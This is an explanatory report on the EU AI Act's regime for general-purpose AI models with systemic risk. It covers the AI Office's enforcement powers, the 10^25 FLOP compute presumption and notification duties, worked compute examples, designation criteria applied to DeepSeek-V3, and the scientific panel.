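# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

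## The AI Office, systemic-risk models and what an early warning would require

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August that year, with its parts taking effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and the duties increase with the danger of the use. The Act bans a few uses and sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" ones, for example in hiring or policing. For many others, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI.

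Chapter V of the Act covers the models underlying such products, including the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not include this chapter in its 2021 proposal. Legislators added it during the negotiations and made the Commission responsible for enforcing it, through a part of its staff called the AI Office.

### The Office's place in the Commission

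The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside its directorate-general for digital policy. The Office has no legal personality, unlike the European Medicines Agency. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, it is a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Fines and formal demands for documents are therefore Commission acts. The Office also promotes the technology it supervises. In August 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. According to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, his work covers "innovation and adoption" as well as the testing of models.

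National market surveillance authorities police most AI systems in their own countries, but Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to police general-purpose AI models. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, say this makes the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. There is also a practical reason. One model enters all 27 national markets at once and may underlie thousands of products, and few national authorities could hire people able to test it.

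Others can still prompt the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and runs a guide to the Act, lists three ways. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work depends on it, a company that builds on someone else's model can lodge a complaint against the model's maker, and the scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a formal alert. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers.

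The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a recent amendment generally known as the AI Omnibus, widened the Office's remit over products. The Office alone now supervises AI systems that come from the same company or corporate group as the model inside them, with exceptions such as systems for law enforcement. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. When supervising these products, its officials may enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. They have no such right of entry when they supervise a model as such, but the Commission can request information, evaluate the model and request corrective measures. The amendment also provides that the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of experts.

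### Which models count

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come on the market. The scope of that exception has since been disputed.

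The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply whether the model is free or paid, and wherever the provider is based.

Systemic risk has a narrower definition, with three parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 describes as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
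- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it.

This wording affects early warning in two ways. Foreseeable effects are enough, so a model can be treated as dangerous before it harms anyone. What counts as high-impact also depends on the best models of the day, so the standard changes over time.

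The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives several examples of systemic risk, including lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. The Commission's August 2026 announcement added offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. In 2024 the Commission also accepted that a model behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the most advanced capabilities. The Act deals with the difficulty by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belong in the category, and by letting the Commission add models below that threshold by decision.

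The Commission has issued guidelines on these concepts, but they are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What providers must do

The table lists the duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, with Article 53 taken from the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. A provider of a systemic-risk model must meet both sets of duties.

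| Models | The provider must | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it | Those companies |
| | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No recipient named |
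| | Publish a summary of the training content | The public |
| Systemic-risk models only (Article 55) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | No recipient named |
| | Assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level | No recipient named |
| | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
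| | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | No recipient named |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The right-hand column matters most for warning. Of the eight duties, only incident reporting obliges a provider to send the Office information it has not requested, and a serious incident by definition has already led to harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The evidence most likely to reveal a danger beforehand is in the provider's own evaluations and risk assessments, which Article 55 itself does not oblige the provider to hand over unprompted. Two other channels partly fill this gap. Article 52 requires a provider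 to notify the Commission when a model meets the computing threshold, or when the provider knows that it will, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to submit reports on their models.

### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. During that year, the Office could not compel a provider to answer its questions, demand access to a model or impose a fine, even if the provider was breaking the law.

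During that year, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which the European Commission describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* as informal exchanges about how providers assess and reduce risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and intends to continue or intensify them now that it has formal powers. Those powers give the Office other options when a dialogue fails. It may now request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, call for measures to reduce a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

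Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers whose models reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For these older models, the Office will have to wait another year before it can require providers to meet all their duties.

The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini confirm in the WSGR Data Advisor that the postponement does not affect the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026, and the amended Article 111 keeps the 2027 deadline for older models.

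### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", for example, does not specify which risks to assess, which tests to run or how much reduction is enough. To fill in the detail, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers under Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few that make systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way of showing compliance. A provider that does not adopt the Code must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties, and the Commission judges whether it has.

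Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models circulate widely, are also missing from the list.

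Signing the Code brings lighter treatment. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and to extend them "increased trust". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, infers that complaints and alerts from outside the Commission will matter more as a result. The inference is reasonable, because an official who checks whether a company followed its agreed procedure may learn little about a danger that the procedure missed. The Office can demand everything the Act allows from Meta, which did not sign, but it cannot count on Meta for the regular reports that signatories have promised.

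### Four questions from the study of warning

When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, told the press that "Europe anticipated this development", Verdict reported. She meant that the Union had a law ready. Anticipating a specific danger from a specific model is a different task, and people in military intelligence have studied that kind of task longest.

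Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic case study. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the telling signals were scattered among the Army, the Navy and the State Department, mixed with many irrelevant ones, and no one saw them all. A warning in late November led the Army's commander in Hawaii to guard against sabotage. The last warning, sent on the morning of 7 December, went by commercial telegraph and reached him after the attack. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades on strategic warning in US intelligence, drew a general lesson in *Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook written in the early 1970s and published openly in 2002. She argues that a warning is a judgement about what incomplete signs mean, and that it achieves nothing until a decision-maker has received it and understood it as a warning.

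Four questions follow for any arrangement that is supposed to give early warning, the AI Office's included:

- Does the information exist before the harm? A provider's test results can. A report on an incident cannot, except as a sign of the next one.
- Does it reach the Office in time? That depends on what remains possible when it arrives. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but nobody can call back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so for an open-weight model the useful moment ends at publication.
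- Is anyone charged with judging it? The Act gives the Office the task of monitoring whether providers comply. Whether a model is dangerous is a separate question, since a provider may follow every rule and still have built something that its tests failed to understand. A power to look into that is also weaker than a duty to do so.
- Must it be passed to somebody who can act? The Office can put pressure on the provider. It cannot patch a hospital's computers or guard a laboratory, and those who can do these things may work for a national ministry or a private firm.

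The comparison with military intelligence has limits. Warning ought to be easier for the Office, because Japan was hiding its plans, whereas a provider must answer the Office truthfully and risks a fine for misleading answers. But the developers of a new model, unlike an admiral who knows what attack he is planning, often cannot tell what it will do until they or its users have tried it.

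## The 10^25 FLOP presumption and the duty to notify

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out which models are classified as having systemic risk and when their providers must notify the Commission. Both articles rely on the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 of them.

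### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as amended to 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. Paragraph 1(a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems. Paragraph 1(b) covers models that the Commission designates by decision.

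Paragraph 2 presumes, without requiring a test first, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider that disagrees must produce evidence to the contrary.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, leave the choice of benchmarks to delegated acts, binding rules that the Commission can adopt later under the Act. Until it does, the Commission recognises a duty to notify only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when another company heavily modifies a model already in the category. A developer that matched the best models with far less computation would seem to satisfy the wording of paragraph 1(a), but on the Commission's reading it would have no duty to notify.

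### The two-week notice

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must contain enough information to show that the condition has been or will be met. In particular, the Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. It does not ask every provider for test results, a release date or a description of what the model is expected to do.

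The second trigger relies on providers allocating computing resources well in advance, which, according to Recital 112 of the Act, lets them know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also tell providers to estimate the total before they begin the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during and after training.

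Continued monitoring matters because the Commission treats everything the same provider later does to a model as part of one life cycle. Training after release adds to the compute total, so a model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold months after it goes on the market.

When the regime began on 2 August 2025, providers that had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for release after that date had two weeks to notify the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that have still not notified. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk.

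### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) allows a provider to submit arguments with its notice that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The obvious argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to include details such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model will use.

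High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so the Commission will consider whether the model is among them at the time of notification and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but its provider would have a much better case for rebutting the presumption today.

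A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to safeguards such as filters for dangerous requests, because the Commission regards the underlying model as still posing the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider can rely on the same safeguards later, when it has to show under Article 55 that it has reduced the risk.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a hearing and access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

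Accepting a provider's arguments poses the greater risk to early warning, because a provider that notifies before training can argue only from forecasts, and models sometimes perform better than their developers predicted. The Commission therefore requires the provider to notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information proves seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can still designate the model later.

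### What counts towards the total

The legislators wanted a cumulative figure, and recital 111 of the Act mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
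|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, at any stage | Testing the model, including adversarial testing |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the data thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The earlier training of any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one |
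| | Training helper models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Under the strict rule on discarded data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. The rule on merging models is stricter than outside experts had advised. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered a merger of ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. It recommended counting only the largest, but conceded that a developer might exploit this to hide compute. The Commission's rule appears to give 10^26 FLOP.

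Providers can calculate the total in two ways. The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. According to Erben and colleagues, U is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

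The operations method starts from the model, and for a dense language model, in which every parameter is active at each step, a simple approximation works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the two passes the computer makes over each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P includes only those.

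The simple formula is a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from it and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods still usually agree to within a factor of two.

A provider may use any method to estimate training compute, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. It could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was slightly above 10^25, and would not have to give notice.

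### Models that another company has modified

The European Commission considers a company that further trains an existing model to be the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the new model is one too, and the company must notify the Commission. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold.

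Because the indicative threshold for modifications is a third of the original model's training compute, the largest models leave the most room for unreported changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, as much compute as it takes for a new model to be presumed to pose systemic risk, without passing the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed one would burden those who modify large models more than those who modify small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

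### Two worked examples

Take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size that xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^25 by this figure gives 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. The table shows how the result changes with utilisation and with a smaller cluster, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

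| Cluster | Utilisation | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 20% | 5.8 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 40% | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 60% | 1.9 days |
| 16,384 H100s | 40% | 17.7 days |

A dense model with 400 billion parameters takes 6 × 400 billion, or 2.4 × 10^12, FLOP per training token, so it reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens. That is a small part of a modern training run. The Commission's examples include two much smaller models whose developers used 36 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, the 400-billion-parameter model would pass the threshold less than an eighth of the way through training and finish at about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

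If the owner of the large cluster waits until the model has crossed the threshold and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission hears about it on the 17th day of training, when total compute is nearly six times the threshold. Training usually lasts two to four months, so even this notice would come well before release. Before training starts the total is zero, so notice at that stage is possible only under the clause about knowing that the condition "will be met".

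Even that clause does not guarantee advance notice. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically become certain they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, though this estimate relies on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees. A provider that becomes certain one week before the run and takes the full two weeks to notify will do so a week into training, when the cluster in the example would already have done 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify "without delay", but the only fixed limit is two weeks.

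Erben and colleagues proposed three notices instead of the one Article 52 requires: the first when the company settles its allocation of compute, normally three to four weeks before training, a fuller one at the end of training, and another when the model is final. They also warned that the first notice has limited value for judging risk, because the model does not exist yet. Its main use is to give the Office time to prepare, so that if assembling specialists and setting up tests takes four weeks, the Office can be ready when training ends.

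### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of more than 3,700 models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They include models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, two from the French company Mistral AI, and several from Chinese developers. Epoch could not confidently rule out that a further 22 models also reach this threshold. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

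These figures are rough. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, although the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

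The list also stops around mid-2025, so it is best read as a minimum. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the news service MLex, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Epoch AI separately projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

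No public count of notifications exists to compare with these estimates. The European Commission reports only that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since August 2025. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. That list would not show when each notice arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether any provider has given notice before training began. Most of the models that Epoch lists came out early enough to benefit from the grace period until August 2027, if they were on the EU market.

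The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note that MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

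### Whether compute is a good signal

Compute is useful for early warning because a company can work it out from a purchasing plan before training a model, whereas a benchmark can only be run on a trained model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve regulatory scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Erben and colleagues, in a study Heim co-wrote, add that compute also tracks cost, so the regulatory burden falls on companies that can afford it.

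*Training Compute Thresholds* and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) both recommend compute as a filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. The debate is over how much this filter now misses.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Erben and colleagues cite the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. DeepSeek trained V3 on just 2,048 chips, and none of its models are among the 33 models Epoch counts.

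How serious this is depends on the purpose of the threshold. Erben and colleagues put that question to the Commission but do not answer it. If the purpose is to learn what abilities are coming, a fixed threshold may work reasonably well, because the companies with the largest clusters can also use better algorithms and will usually reach a new ability first. If the purpose is to catch every model with a dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves, and the number of models to supervise will grow quickly. The second purpose matters most for open-weight models, because an ability once confined to a few companies' servers may reach everyone through a small model whose provider did not have to notify the Commission.

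Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They believe that 10^25 now captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 reach 10^26. They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, that rule would have covered six of the 25. Either change would make the supervisors' work more manageable, but the duty to notify would no longer cover models between 10^25 FLOP and the new threshold.

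A small model distilled from a larger one can acquire much of its ability with a fraction of the recorded compute, because the parent model's training does not count. The Commission does count the compute the parent uses to generate private training data, though this may be modest. Because the Commission interprets a model's life cycle broadly, the notification for a parent model may also cover the provider's own distilled versions. Neither point does much to solve the problem when one company distils another's model.

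Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model tries out answers, and a scoring system rewards the good ones. The computation that updates the model counts towards the threshold, so a company that planned a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP can pass 10^25 FLOP months later. Its first notice would then concern a model that already has most of its abilities. The simple formula can also understate the total, because the model may generate many attempts for each update. The hardware method includes this computation automatically, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it.

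Models such as OpenAI's o1 become more capable by spending more computation on each answer, which training totals don't include. Epoch AI kept o1 and o3 on its list because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is above the threshold. It judged that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it. The objection that training totals miss run-time computation is therefore stronger for small reasoning models than for the flagships.

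The usual reply to these gaps is that the Act does not rely on compute alone. The Commission can also designate models, and Article 51(3) allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Joint Research Centre has proposed ways to identify high-impact capabilities and to use a model's reach as a criterion, in a collection of six studies that the European Commission (2025) announced in October 2025. These proposals would improve the classification of finished models, but they would not replace compute as a source of notice before training, and Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened.

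Providers supply every figure in their own notifications. The guidelines let them choose one of two methods for counting compute, but Erben and colleagues recommend that they report the results of both, so that officials can look into large discrepancies. They also recommend that officials investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The choice of method hardly matters for the largest models, since an error of 30% cannot bring 3 × 10^26 FLOP below the 10^25 threshold.

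An undeclared training run is much harder to deal with. Cloud companies hold records that could reveal one, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives legal authority to demand them. They also suggest a register of large computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel. They doubt that comprehensive checking is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

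## Designation by decision and the scientific panel's alerts

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally enters the systemic-risk category only if the Commission issues a decision designating it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts.

### The power to designate

To designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must find that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a model can qualify through its effect on the Union alone. According to *Recital 111*, these individual decisions complement the general threshold.

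Article 52 grants the power to designate models in two places. Paragraph 1 lets the Commission designate a model when it learns of a systemic risk that the provider has not notified. Paragraph 4 grants a general power that also covers models whose providers had nothing to notify. Both paragraphs use the word "may", so the Commission can decline to designate a model that meets every criterion, and it has no deadline for deciding.

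The panel can send an alert that a model poses a concrete risk or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Oddly, paragraph 4 cites only the first kind as a basis for designation, although the second bears directly on classification. The gap probably has little effect, because Article 51 refers to the panel's alerts in general and the Commission can always act on its own initiative.

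The provider of a designated model takes on the Article 55 duties and, if the model is open-source, loses the exemption that comes with publishing its weights.

Articles 51 and 52 have applied since 2 August 2025, so the Commission could have designated a model in the year before its enforcement powers began. It would have had to rely on public information and whatever the provider chose to disclose.

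### Seven criteria applied to one model

Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. The annex does not weight them, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model can score low on some and still qualify. The Commission can update the list by delegated act.

DeepSeek-V3 illustrates how far public information can support a designation decision. DeepSeek released this open-weight language model on 26 December 2024, together with a technical report. The example is hypothetical because Article 52 did not apply yet. The model suits it well because DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and disclosed more about the training than most developers do.

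| Annex XIII criterion | What was public about DeepSeek-V3 | Could officials answer it from public facts? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 671 billion, of which about 37 billion are active for each token | Yes |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, with little about their origin | Size yes, quality no |
| (c) Training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy | About 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million | Yes, if they trusted the developer |
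| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Text in, text out | Types yes, but no official thresholds existed |
| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Test scores, and weights that anyone could test | Largely |
| (f) Reach in the internal market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | No figure from DeepSeek | No |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No figure from DeepSeek | No |

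The compute estimate comes from the operations method, counting only the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's estimated training compute is a third of the threshold. The formula leaves out the later stages of training, but DeepSeek reported that pre-training took about 96% of its chip-hours, so including those stages would not have brought the total up to the threshold.

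Criterion (a) is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3 because Annex XIII does not specify which parameter count to use. Officials could record 671 billion parameters, which would make V3 larger than Llama 3.1 405B, or 37 billion, which would make it fairly small.

Criterion (e) is the most informative about danger. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Officials would not have had to rely on DeepSeek's figure, because anyone could download the weights and repeat the test. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored well above all three, so V3 was close to the frontier but not at it. Autonomy and tool use are harder to judge, because they depend on the software each user puts around the model.

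On these facts, V3 was a borderline case at the start of 2025. The Commission could have argued that it matched widely used leading models, and DeepSeek could have answered that o1 had already raised the standard. The Commission's argument would be much weaker today, because newer models are far more capable.

The example also shows that designation has limits as an early warning. Nearly all the useful facts became public on the day DeepSeek released V3's weights. Officials could have worked through criteria (a) to (e) within days, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days after V3. A prompt designation of V3 might have covered R1 too, given the Commission's broad view of a model's life cycle. To act before a release, the Commission would have to learn of the model from its provider, a whistleblower or someone else with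 inside knowledge.

### Whether popularity alone is enough

The two criteria that outsiders could not assess for V3 both concern reach. DeepSeek knows how many people have registered for its app and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, but not how many use copies of the weights elsewhere. A German company that runs V3 on its own servers does not have to register with DeepSeek, so it would not count towards the 10,000 business users in criterion (f). For open-weight models, the number of registered users may greatly understate actual use.

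*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, proposes measuring reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model through an app or an API. It recommends that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users to the enforcement authority. These reports would supply the missing figures for hosted services, but not for copies that other companies run.

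Röttger and colleagues also explain why a popular model of ordinary ability might belong in the systemic-risk category. A chat assistant influences what its users read and how they understand it. A slight political slant, a gender stereotype or a wrong account of climate change has little effect in one conversation, but across millions it can shift public opinion. The researchers accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. They consider it relevant because widely used models are almost certainly having these effects already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic misuse of the most capable models is.

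The legal basis for designating a model on reach alone is uncertain. Article 51 supports it by accepting equivalent "impact" as an alternative to equivalent capabilities, and Annex XIII does so by presuming a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. However, Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a merely popular model lacks. Röttger and colleagues regard the use of reach in classification as legally feasible, but they treat it as one criterion among several, and their study does not bind the Commission.

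A model's reach is a late signal of systemic risk, because the model gains users only after its release. Reach could still help the Commission deal with harms that build up gradually, such as bias, since there is time to act after many people have started using the model. But it would do little about an ability that a single malicious user could exploit on the day of release.

### Reassessment and the public list

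A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but not until six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start therefore has to challenge it in the EU courts, normally within two months.

A provider's most likely new reason for requesting reassessment is that other models have improved, though the designated model's user numbers may have grown in the meantime. The Commission must take the request into account but can choose whether to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, a provider whose model the Commission designated on 1 March 2027 could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could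 ask again from 1 June 2028. The Act does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers a request.

Article 52(6) sets no date for the first edition of the public list of systemic-risk models, and no list is publicly known as of late November 2026. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk links related documents beneath each article, and under Article 52 it links only to the guidelines on general-purpose models. The exception for trade secrets might justify leaving out a model still in training, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding the names of models that companies already sell openly.

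No designation is publicly known either, though this is weaker evidence than the missing list. Article 52 contains no separate duty to announce a designation, so without the list, the Commission could have designated a model without outsiders knowing. A company choosing a model for its product also cannot look up whether the provider is subject to the stricter duties.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

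Article 68 of the Act created the scientific panel to support the Commission's enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI. Besides sending alerts, its members advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and help to develop methods for testing models. They can also assist national authorities on request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission chose to fill all 60 places, for renewable two-year terms.

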